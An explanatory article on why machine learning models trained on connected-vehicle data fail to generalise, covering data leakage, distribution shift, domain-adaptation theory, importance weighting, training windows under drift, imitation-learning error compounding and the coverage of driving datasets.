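# Why machine learning models trained on connected-vehicle data struggle to generalise

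## Connected vehicles and the assumption behind their models

A connected vehicle exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside units (radio devices on traffic lights and other street equipment), a mobile network or its maker's servers. Carmakers, road agencies and researchers train machine learning models on these data to detect obstacles, forecast traffic, steer the car or predict the quality of its radio link. A model can score very well on its developers' own test and then do much worse on another road, in another car or a year later. The usual explanation is that the new data differ from the training data.

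US import rules, in the *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations, define a connected vehicle as a road vehicle whose onboard equipment communicates wirelessly with any other network or device, whether by short-range radio, cellular link or satellite. The rules exclude vehicles rated above 4,536 kilograms (10,000 pounds) from their scope, but heavy trucks carry similar equipment, and researchers study their data too.

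### What the vehicles record and what models learn from it

A connected vehicle observes its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and gets its position from a satellite receiver. Inside the car, control units exchange readings such as throttle position and brake pressure over shared wiring called the CAN bus. The vehicle's radio measures the strength of its own connection and receives messages from other vehicles.

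According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *BTS Transportation Probe Data Guide*, a connected vehicle broadcasts a basic safety message with its position, speed and acceleration ten times a second, and direct links reach roughly 850 to 1,650 feet. It also sends routine position reports every one to five seconds and separate messages for events such as collisions. Every record has a time, coordinates, heading and speed, but only some vehicles report hard braking, wiper status and lane-departure warnings, so the available inputs vary by vehicle.

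Models turn these data into several kinds of output. A typical pair for each task looks like this:

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | One camera image | A box around each road user, with its class |
| Trajectory prediction | Positions of nearby vehicles over the last few seconds | Their positions over the next few seconds |
| Driving | Camera images, current speed and planned route | Steering and braking commands |
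| Network-quality prediction | Signal strength, position and speed | Data rate a few seconds later |
| Fault detection | A series of brake-pressure readings | Fault or no fault |

### Training, testing and the independence assumption

*Towards Intelligent Vehicular Networks* (Liang, Ye and Li, 2018) divides machine learning into two stages. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit a set of examples. In testing, the trained model makes predictions for other examples, and the developer counts the errors.

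The error count can predict errors in future use only under an assumption, usually that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that one sample does not help predict the next. Identically distributed means that every sample, in training, in testing and later on the road, comes from the same distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each combination of input x and correct output y occurs. If both conditions hold, the average error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the error in use, and its random uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of test samples n grows. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* that the statistical methods behind automated driving typically rely on this assumption, and that performance can fall quickly when it fails.

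Data collected from a moving vehicle almost inevitably violate the assumption that samples are independent. A car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so two successive camera frames show nearly the same scene. If n samples from one drive have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they estimate a mean about as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent samples would. One minute of video at ten frames a second gives 600 frames, but with an average correlation of only 0.1, they are equivalent to about ten independent frames for estimating that mean.

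The problem gets worse when a developer randomly splits samples into training and test sets. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes the typical case, in which one frame of a driving video goes into the training set and the next into the test set. The model is then tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on.

Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPEST*, measured how much this matters for driver identification, the task of telling from pedal, steering and other signals who is at the wheel. One of their datasets holds ten drivers who each made four drives in a Kia Soul. They tested four neural networks with three ways of dividing the data:

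- With a random division, every network named the right driver more than 99% of the time.
- With the first 80% of each drive for training and the last 20% for testing, accuracy ranged from 67% to 94%.
- With one whole drive per driver kept out of training, accuracy ranged from 17% to 66%. Guessing among ten drivers gives about 10%.

A slowly changing signal such as engine temperature probably explains part of this, because it works like a timestamp. A network can match a reading at 10:15 to a memorised one from 10:14 and identify the driver without having learned anything about driving style. The first drop is the clearer evidence of dependence between samples, because the driver, car and day stay the same and the main change is that neighbouring samples are removed. The second drop also includes real differences between drives.

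The same problem limits the paper's main result, 91.7% accuracy in identifying 45 truck drivers. Each driver made only one drive, lasting 40 to 60 minutes, so however the data are split, they cannot show whether the network recognises the driver or the drive. Musgrove and colleagues removed coordinates and some temperatures beforehand, which should help, but on the Kia data their network reached only 41% to 66% accuracy on an unseen drive.

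Assigning each whole drive to either training or testing is still not enough if the drives pass along the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Zenseact, showed this for online mapping, in which a model predicts the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car from its current sensor data. The study examined two standard datasets, nuScenes (from Boston and Singapore) and Argoverse 2 (from six US cities), whose makers had split the recordings by time. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 85% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2 the shares were 45% and 42%. A model can do well on such a test by recognising a building and recalling the map it memorised there. When the researchers separated training and test areas geographically, some methods lost more than 45 points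 of mean average precision, a detection score that runs from 0 to 100.

The comparison also shows that a raw sample count is a poor measure of variety. Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes, but they fall into only 1.7 times as many 60-metre cells of road.

Developers who buy their data cannot make sure that all trips by one car end up in the same set, whether training or test. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics notes that commercial records give each trip its own scrambled identifier and include no lasting identifier for the vehicle, so a buyer can only keep each trip whole within one set.

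A new city breaks the other half of the assumption, that the data are identically distributed. Collecting more samples from Boston, even perfectly independent ones, would give a more precise estimate of a model's error there but would not help estimate its error in Singapore. Lane markings and the mix of vehicles differ, and Ullrich and colleagues list pedestrian habits and tolerance of traffic violations among the things that vary between countries. The sample of cars is also uneven, because connected vehicles are overrepresented in regions where buyers prefer the makes that carry the equipment.

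The online-mapping researchers tested the two problems separately, one on new streets in familiar cities and the other on new cities. On nuScenes, the second test is milder than a move to an entirely new city, because the dataset covers only two cities and the held-out areas are districts of Singapore, while another Singapore district stays in the training set.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

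Any difference between the training distribution and the one in use is a distribution shift. To say what changed, it helps to split the joint distribution into factors, which is possible in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of an output given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of an input given the output. With p for the source (the setting of training) and q for the target (the setting of use), the three standard cases are:

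- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). A pedestrian detector trained mostly on daytime images goes to work at night. Dark images become common, but the correct label for any given image is what it always was.
- Label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x|y) = p(x|y). One city has far more cyclists than another, and a cyclist looks the same to the camera in both.
- Concept drift: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). A city changes the timing of its traffic lights, and the same queue at the same junction, which used to mean a one-minute delay, now means two.

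These cases overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed normally changes p(y|x) too. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of an epidemic, when a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia although pneumonia produces the same cough as before. On the road, the same jolt in a motion sensor is more likely to mean a pothole after a hard winter than after a mild one. It is therefore more useful to ask which distribution stayed fixed than which one changed. Label shift is the natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a pothole causes a jolt.

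Researchers also define "concept drift" differently. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) apply the term to any change over time in the joint distribution, including a change in p(x) alone, and note that a growing number of publications do the same. Under that definition, a report of concept drift in traffic data may mean only that rush hour got busier.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the type of shift matters. Ullrich and colleagues argue that noticing a shift is more important in practice than classifying it, because the processes that generate complex driving data are often unknown. That seems right for raising an alarm, but not for repairing the model. Lipton and colleagues observe that a developer with only unlabelled data from the new setting cannot correct the model without assuming something about what stayed the same.

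### Change over time and differences between sources

The three definitions apply equally to two cities and to two seasons, so they do not specify where a shift comes from. Data are non-stationary if their distribution changes over time, and heterogeneous if it differs between sources such as vehicles, sensors or cities. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes two research fields that study these situations. One typically compares a batch of source data with a batch of target data, and the other follows a stream. The mathematics of the shift is the same, but the engineering differs because a change over time requires continuous monitoring.

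Traffic data can be non-stationary even at a single junction. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) uses traffic counts from an intersection in Orem, Utah, in five-minute steps. In one experiment, the training data come from the morning peak and the test data come from midday and the evening peak. The place and equipment stay the same, but the flows through the junction change within hours. Vehicle data from that junction can also be heterogeneous, since one car might report hard braking while the car beside it has no such field.

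Fleet data are usually both heterogeneous and non-stationary. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes vehicles that pass between city streets, highways, construction zones and bad weather. For example, one delivery van might work downtown in the morning and on the highway in the afternoon, while another does the reverse. Their data differ from each other in the morning, which is heterogeneity, and each van's own data change over the day, which is non-stationarity. The data change even if conditions on both routes stay the same, because the vans move between them. *C2FL* (2026) deals with this combination in federated learning, in which vehicles send model updates to a server and keep their raw data. Nearby vehicles tend to have similar data, so one response is to train a separate model for each group, but a vehicle that drives out of its region then has the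 wrong model.

### A pothole detector when potholes become rarer

Pothole detection is a current application that shows how much a shift can change the usefulness of an unchanged model. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) announced that its robotaxis had identified about 500 potholes across the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo plans to extend the programme to cities with harsh freeze-thaw cycles, where potholes are presumably more common. The calculation below considers the opposite shift, from a bad road network to a good one.

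Take a detector with 95% sensitivity, so that it flags 95% of the road segments that have a pothole, and 98% specificity, so that it stays silent on 98% of those that do not. Under label shift both figures carry over to a new city. Lipton and colleagues prove this in one line: the model's output depends on the true label only through the input, so if p(x|y) is fixed, the probability of each output given the label is fixed too. What a repair crew cares about is precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With π for the share of segments that have a pothole:

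precision = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.02(1 − π))

For 10,000 segments this gives:

| | 10% have potholes | 1% have potholes |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with a pothole | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 950 | 95 |
| Missed potholes | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 180 | 198 |
| Precision | 84% | 32% |
| Accuracy over all segments | 97.7% | 98.0% |

About one trip in six is wasted in the first city, compared with two in three in the second. Yet accuracy, the figure developers most often report, is slightly higher in the second city. Accuracy is a poor measure there because a program that never reports a pothole would be 99% accurate.

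It is realistic for 10% of the intervals recorded on a test route to contain a pothole. In *Intelligent Pothole Detection and Road Condition Assessment*, Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2017) trained a detector on motion-sensor data from a phone in one car with one driver. They used a single route, which they chose for its mix of smooth and damaged stretches, and about 10% of their two-second intervals contained a pothole. The detector found 42% of the pothole intervals, with 78% precision and 92.9% accuracy, which implies a specificity of about 98.7%. On roads where 1% of intervals contain a pothole, the same detector's precision would fall to about 24%, while its accuracy would rise to 98%.

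Bhatt and colleagues reported enough to make that calculation, but many others do not. *Real-time pothole detection with onboard sensors and camera on vehicles* (Muthuselvam, Raj and Mohanaprasad, 2025) gives 98.1% accuracy as its main result, from about 2 kilometres of one local road with 26 potholes. Honda and the state of Ohio ran a pilot covering over 3,000 miles, for which the University of Cincinnati's *AI technology could change how potholes are repaired in Ohio* (2026) reports 89% accuracy on potholes. Without the share of road that had potholes, and separate rates for misses and false alarms, readers cannot use either figure to predict how many alarms would be right in another state.

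Label shift can be corrected without new labels. If π is the share of road segments with potholes, the detector's overall alarm rate in the new city must equal 0.95π + 0.02(1 − π), and an operator can observe that rate. In the second city it is 2.93%, so π is (0.0293 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 1%. Lipton and colleagues generalise this to any number of classes, then retrain the model with each example weighted by how much more or less common its class has become. Here a pothole example would get a weight of 0.1 and a clean segment a weight of 1.1. The retrained detector should raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more potholes.

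All of this depends on potholes looking and feeling the same in both places. Suppose that snow fills some of them and sensitivity drops to 60%, in a city where 10% of segments have potholes. The alarm rate is then 7.8%, and the formula returns a pothole rate of 6.2%. That answer is wrong but plausible, so somebody has to check the road to catch the error. In Waymo's pilot, users of the navigation app Waze can confirm or reject the potholes that the cars report, which measures precision directly. Potholes that users report on streets where the cars raised no alarm could give some idea of how many the cars miss.

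## What learning theory says about error on changed data

The pothole correction worked because the developer knew what stayed the same between the two cities. More often, a developer has labelled data from one city and unlabelled data from another, but does not know what, if anything, stayed the same between them. Learning theory can still provide an upper bound on the error in the new city, but calculating part of that bound requires labels from that city, which the developer does not have.

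### A ceiling on error in a new city

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result for models that answer yes or no, for example whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. Take a class H of possible models, such as all possible settings of one neural network. With S for the source and T for the target, every model h in the class satisfies:

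err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- err_S(h) and err_T(h) are the shares of inputs on which h is wrong in the source and in the target.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two input distributions. Pick two models from H and find how often they disagree in the source, then how often they disagree in the target. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares that any pair of models can produce.
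- λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single model in H can reach. It is small if one model could do well in both places.

Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 3% of images from its home city, half the divergence is 0.10, and the best joint model is wrong on 1% of images in each city, so that λ is 0.02. The ceiling is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.15. The proof follows the same arithmetic:

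1. At home, the detector is wrong on 3% of images and the joint model on 1%, so the two disagree on at most 4%.
2. Moving to the new city can raise their disagreement by at most 10 percentage points, to 14%.
3. In the new city, the detector can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint model or where the joint model is wrong too. That is at most 14% + 1% = 15% of images.

The developer can estimate the divergence without pedestrian labels by pooling unlabelled images from both cities, marking each with its city and training a classifier to tell the cities apart. If the two samples are the same size and the best classifier has an error rate of e, then d = 2(1 − 2e). The divergence ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it is perfect. The 0.10 in the example corresponds to a classifier that is right 55% of the time.

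Strictly, this classifier must come from a richer class than H that can mark the inputs on which any two models in H disagree. Finding the best classifier is also computationally intractable, even for simple linear models. Ben-David and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary linear classifier and used its error to estimate the divergence. This underestimates the true divergence, so it cannot provide a guarantee, which requires an upper bound.

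### Why the ceiling is often too high to use

Street images from two cities differ in architecture, vegetation and light, so a classifier could probably tell them apart with far more than 55% accuracy. At 75% accuracy, half the divergence is already 0.5, so the upper bound on the error is above the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

The upper bound on error is loose because it allows for the worst pair of models in the class, and the developer's detector may be unlike either. If two cities differ only in the colour of their bus stops, a classifier can tell their images apart perfectly, but a pedestrian detector that ignores that colour will make as many mistakes in the new city as in the old one.

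Limited data loosen the bound further, because the full theorem adds a term for estimating the divergence from a sample. This term grows with the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 1,600 inputs has a VC dimension of 1,601. Even for that small model, the extra term needs roughly 100 million unlabelled examples from each place to fall below 0.10.

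The divergence still seems useful for comparing candidate sources. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on models that judged whether Amazon product reviews were positive, with clothing reviews as the target and other product categories as the sources. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the ceiling was too high to be a useful estimate of the error. But the more distant categories produced higher error on clothing. A developer with recordings from five cities could use the same comparison to guess which city's data would best train a model for a sixth.

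Many vehicle models predict a quantity, such as a data rate or a position, rather than a yes-or-no label. *Domain Adaptation* extends the approach to these tasks with a related distance that works for arbitrary measures of error.

### The part that needs labels

The loose terms can be estimated, but λ cannot, because it includes a model's error in the new city. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough labels to measure that error accurately would not need to adapt an old model. They assumed that λ was negligible for product reviews, which seems fair because words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a kettle.

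Traffic offers fewer such assurances. Suppose a model uses the queue at a junction to predict whether the delay will exceed 90 seconds. The city then retimes its traffic lights, which flips the right answer for 30% of the queues. If the queues themselves look the same as before, the divergence is zero. But any model that relies on the queue alone must be wrong about each of those queues either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.30. A model that was wrong 3% of the time is now wrong between 27% and 33% of the time, and unlabelled data can't reveal the increase, however much is collected.

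Labels from the new city can expose this kind of change and can also be used for training. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how heavily to weight a small labelled target set against a large source set. For a model with a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715, their formula gives the source data no weight once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target examples. This holds even with an infinite amount of source data, because adding more cannot remove the bias caused by drawing it from a different distribution. The threshold rises in proportion to the VC dimension, so it would presumably be much higher for a large neural network.

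### Reweighting old data to resemble new conditions

Under covariate shift, where the correct output for each input stays the same, a developer can try to correct for the change. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source example by w(x) = q(x) / p(x), the frequency of its input in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The pothole example did this by class, and here the weights depend on the input. Take a detector trained mostly by day that will work equally by day and night:

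| | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Detector's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 2% |
| Night | 10% | 50% | 5 | 12% |

The ordinary average error on the source data is 3%. The weighted average is 7%, which is exactly the error the detector will have in the target. A developer can use the weighted average to predict performance or can minimise it in training.

Now suppose that 40% of the target images are ordinary day images, 40% are ordinary night images and 20% show snow, while the source has no snow images. The weights for day and night become 0.44 and 4, and the weighted error is 5.6%. If the detector fails on half of the snow images, its true error is 15.6%. No choice of weights can correct this, because the source has no snow images to weight.

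Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that if the source covers everything that occurs in the target, the correctly weighted loss equals the target loss for every model. They also proved that if the target contains anything the source lacks, the weighted loss is lower than the target loss for every model, which is dangerous for a vehicle because the model then looks more accurate than it is.

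Their remedy needs a small labelled sample from the target. A separate program sorts this sample into examples that resemble the training data and examples that do not. The method uses the familiar examples to estimate the weights and trains directly on the unfamiliar ones. In their illustration, a model had to separate red points from blue in a square divided into four smaller squares. The training data covered only the two squares on the left, and the target sample had one point in each of the four. With one arrangement of colours, ordinary weighting still worked, presumably because the boundary on the left happened to continue to the right. With another it failed completely, while the extended method worked in both. One labelled point per square is enough in this toy problem, but a real road has far more than four kinds of scene, and somebody has to find and label the missing ones.

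### Rare inputs and very large weights

Inputs that are rare in the source data, rather than absent from it, also cause problems. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) distinguishes regions where source data are thin, in which weighted estimates have high variance, from regions where they are missing, in which weighting does not apply.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of how much precision weighting loses. With 1,000 source images, 100 of them taken at night, the weights in the table leave the equivalent of about 360 equally weighted images. If only 10 of the 1,000 are night images, each gets a weight of 50 and the effective size falls to about 40. Half of the estimate then depends on those ten images, which might all come from one street.

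Developers also have to estimate the weights, often with the same kind of source-versus-target classifier that estimates the divergence. *Mandoline* (2021) describes an experiment where this failed. Its 10,000 source points and 10,000 target points differed in one relevant feature, and every target point also had an irrelevant feature that very few source points shared. In connected-vehicle data, a local style of number plate could be such an irrelevant feature. The classifier assigned huge weights to the few source points with the irrelevant feature, and the weighted estimate was worse than the source average.

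One compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes how a smaller exponent pulls the weights towards one, which reduces the variance but corrects less of the shift. In the example with ten night images, taking square roots restores the effective sample size to about 600, but night images then make up only 9% of the weighted data, compared with a target of 50%.

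For large networks, weighting may also matter less than the formula suggests. A model flexible enough to fit both daytime and night-time data will learn the correct answers without weights if it has enough examples of each. Weighting helps most when a model is too simple to fit both and has to compromise between them. However, a dataset without snow provides no evidence about snow, whatever the model's size.

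### How much old data to keep

When conditions change over time, the developer has to decide how far back the training data should go. With only recent data, the model has few examples and fits the noise in them. Going further back adds examples, but some of them describe a road that has since changed.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, set out this trade-off for independent samples that arrive one at a time. Let r be the number of recent samples in the window and ν the VC dimension of the model class. Let Δ be the most that the distribution can change between one sample and the next. The statistical error is then of the order √(ν/r). The oldest sample comes from a distribution up to about rΔ away from today's, so the drift error is at most of the order rΔ. Leaving out constant factors, the sum to minimise is:

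E(r) = √(ν/r) + rΔ

Setting the derivative to zero gives −½√ν · r^(−3/2) + Δ = 0, so the best window is r = (ν / 4Δ²)^(1/3). Putting this back into E gives a smallest error of about 1.9 (νΔ)^(1/3). With ν = 10, Δ = 0.000001 and one sample a minute, the results are:

| Window | Samples | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | 1,357 | 0.086 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| 9.4 days | 13,572 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
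| 94 days | 135,720 | 0.009 | 0.136 | 0.144 |

In this example, keeping ten times too much data increases the error more than keeping ten times too little. If the road changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the smallest achievable error doubles.

Error falls only slowly as the fleet grows. With 1,000 times as many samples a day, the distribution changes 1,000 times less between one sample and the next, so the smallest error falls by a factor of ten. The best window also becomes ten times shorter in days. This assumes that the extra samples are independent and come from the same distribution at any moment. A fleet spread over several cities meets neither condition very well.

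Until recently, methods for choosing the window needed to know Δ in advance, which is rarely possible in practice. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the latest sample and, at each step, compares the last r samples with the last 2r. If the difference is small enough to be noise, it doubles the window; otherwise it stops. They proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. The constants in the proof are large (one of them is 21), so the guarantee supports the approach but gives only a loose bound on the error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies the same idea to estimating the frequencies of separate categories, which could be cars, buses and bicycles on a street. This version also estimates the distribution's complexity from the data.

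For supervised tasks, the comparison needs recent labels. Traffic forecasting labels take almost no extra work, because the sensors record the actual traffic an hour later, but for pedestrian detection a person has to draw a box around each pedestrian.

Not every change calls for a shorter window. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, argue that a change towards a known outcome, such as warmer weather each summer, is part of the pattern to learn and should not count as drift. Similarly, a forecaster that kept only the last three hours of data would have none from yesterday's evening rush hour when predicting today's, so it makes more sense to keep the older data and give the model the time of day as an input.

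### When a driving model changes its own inputs

A model that steers a car can cause a shift in its own input data, because its steering affects what its cameras see next. The usual way to train such a model is behaviour cloning, in which it learns to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Human drivers mostly stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. A small steering error can take the car into one of these rare situations, where the model is more likely to make another error. The correct action in each situation stays the same, but the situations the model encounters change, so this is a covariate shift. Importance weighting cannot correct it if the recordings contain no such situations.

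Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much worse a model trained to imitate a human can perform than that human. Suppose the model differs from the human at an average rate of ε per step in the situations the human met, and each step of a drive carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the model's expected total penalty can exceed the human's by as much as εT².

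With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the expected extra cost is εT = 0.1 if each error adds a cost of 1 and doesn't affect later steps. The worst case is εT² = 10, a hundred times as much. The extra factor of T arises if, for example, a car makes all of its errors at the first step, when it pulls out into traffic. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means it gets that first step wrong 10% of the time. If it never recovers, it incurs the full cost at all 100 steps, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive and the car still never recovers from the first one, the expected cost is about 4.9.

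Doubling the length of a drive therefore doubles the expected loss from independent errors but can quadruple the loss from compounding ones, until the loss reaches its limit of one per step. An open-loop test, which compares a model's outputs with a recording, can look reassuring because it measures ε in situations that the human driver created and leaves out what happens after the model makes a mistake.

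The quadratic rate is a worst case. In some simulated tasks, including Atari games, the shortfall of behaviour cloning does not grow with T. How fast it grows depends largely on whether the driver can recover from a mistake.

### What corrections on the model's own route change

If the trouble is that the human never visited the situations the model gets into, the natural response is to collect data there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation):

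1. Train a model on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, retrain the model and repeat.

In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert says whether the model's action was right and, if not, what the model should have done. After several rounds of this feedback, the training data include examples of the car near the kerb and the steering that brings it back.

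The error rate ε is now measured in situations that the model itself reaches. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose a good driver can undo any mistake within five steps, so that u is at most 5. With the same ε and T, the bound is 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning. Drifting within a lane is probably recoverable, but if a mistake is irreversible, such as hitting a cyclist, u can be as large as T and the bound returns to 10.

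This condition also explains an apparently contradictory result. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert during training. That proof allows for problems in which one error is fatal, where the expert's corrections cannot help. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot copy the expert exactly, perhaps because a human driver notices things that the cameras miss. These learners also need to interact with their environment, because training on recordings alone leaves them vulnerable to compounding errors.

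The comparison between 0.5 and 10 somewhat overstates the procedure's advantage, because it holds ε at 0.001. Situations near the kerb may be harder than those in the middle of the lane, so the error rate could well be higher once the new data are added. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, and in Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods in both. A crash in a game harms no one, but on a public road an unfinished model can gather data on its own mistakes only if someone is ready to take the wheel, and that person will often intervene before the most informative mistakes happen.

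### What theory leaves to measurement

None of these results can establish which shifts occur on real roads or how large they are. Read and Žliobaitė point out that the literature contains very little evidence about which kinds of drift occur in practice, and that researchers often test their methods on synthetic data or on small, decades-old datasets. But developers can still use the theory to work out which measurements matter.

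If a junction's traffic changes by at most one part in a million per minute, the formula above gives a best training window of about nine days. At one part in ten thousand, the best window is about ten hours. Only repeated measurements at that junction can show which rate is closer to the true one.

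## How vehicle data are collected across regions and fleets

Somebody decides where to drive, when to record and which recordings to keep, and a model can learn only from the recordings that are kept. These decisions shape the training distribution, which learning theory takes as given. Public datasets are the best place to examine the decisions because the makers of those datasets describe them. Carmakers publish much less about what they collect from customers' cars.

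### What the best-known datasets contain

KITTI, an early dataset that researchers still use, comes from one Volkswagen estate car. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe driving it in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days in September and October 2011, always in daylight. They left night, tunnels, fog and rain for later. They also dropped drives without a satellite signal, which may have removed some of the streets where it is hardest to determine a car's location.

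Later teams went to more places and picked their scenes more deliberately. For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) took 15 hours of driving from a larger collection and hand-picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes from it, such as crowded junctions and jaywalkers. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) also hand-picked the scenes in the labelled sensor data for *Argoverse 2*. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes Waymo's dataset for object detection, and *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, meant for models that plan a car's movements. For *CROWD*, Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) covered far more of the world by collecting dashcam videos from YouTube.

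| Dataset and source | Places | Hours | Light and weather | Sensors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, Geiger and colleagues | Karlsruhe area | 6, about a quarter published | Day only, no rain | 4 cameras, 1 lidar | Moving objects in the front camera's view |
| nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues | Boston 55%, Singapore 45% | 5.5 | 12% night, 19% rain | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 23 classes, if at least one lidar or radar point hits the object |
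| Waymo perception, Sun and colleagues | San Francisco 50%, Phoenix 38%, Mountain View 12% | 6.4 | 10% night, 9% dawn | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 4 classes, within 75 m for lidar |
| Argoverse 2 sensor data, Wilson and colleagues | 6 US cities | About 4 | Several seasons, including snow | 9 cameras, 2 lidars | 30 classes, within 5 m of the drivable area |
| nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | 1,282 | No night or heavy rain | Cameras and lidars, published for 128 hours | Machine-made |
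| CROWD, Alam and colleagues | 10,538 localities in 238 countries and territories | 36,204 | 11% of videos night only | 1 dashcam, of varying type | Machine-made, 80 classes |

Only about a tenth of nuScenes and a tenth of Waymo's scenes were recorded at night, and nuPlan has no night scenes. Karnchanachari and colleagues left night and heavy rain out of nuPlan because these conditions would have impaired the perception system that labels the data, so models cannot learn about them from nuPlan. The same system infers the colour of a traffic light from the movement of traffic. It treats cars moving through a junction as a sign that the light is green, so a driver who runs a red light could cause the light to be labelled wrongly.

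A large number of labels can come from a small number of road users. Waymo's lidar data contain about 67,000 boxes around cyclists, but these belong to only 620 tracks, each of which follows one cyclist from frame to frame. The useful sample size for learning what cyclists look like is probably closer to 620 than to 67,000.

A dataset can cover many countries and still be similarly concentrated. In CROWD, 1% of the localities supply 69% of the hours. New York alone has 2,280 hours, more than twice as many as all of Africa. NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* describes a parent dataset of 1,700 hours from 25 countries. When NVIDIA announced that dataset, it listed the United States and two dozen European countries, which would account for all 25 and leave out Asia, Africa and South America.

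A dataset can cover many places but only a short period. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses recordings from 28 countries, all made between June and December 2025, so they include nothing from January to May. Its test set has the same mix of countries as its training set, so it cannot measure how well a model performs in other countries.

### From an event on the road to a training example

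Customers' cars drive much further than research cars, but only a small part of what they sense reaches a training set. If a cyclist carrying a ladder crosses in front of a customer's car at dusk, the car's sensors may record the scene well and the developer may still never see it.

The first obstacle is the volume of data. *Distributed and Communication-Efficient Continuous Data Processing in Vehicular Cyber-Physical Systems* (Havers-Zulka, 2020) explains that attempts to gather all of a fleet's raw data in one place often fail because of limits on communication and storage. The nuPlan recordings, for example, take up more than 200 terabytes for 1,282 hours of driving, or about 156 gigabytes an hour. At 20 megabits a second, a car would need about 17 hours to upload one hour of recordings.

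The car therefore needs a trigger, a rule that decides which moments to keep. *Crowd-sourced machine learning model update through connected vehicles* (2023) proposes that cars send only the data on which a model performs below a set threshold. But the car has no correct labels to check the model against, so it has to use a substitute for measured performance, such as low confidence. It then saves the clip of the cyclist with the ladder if the detector's confidence is low, but not if the detector labels the pair as a parked van with high confidence.

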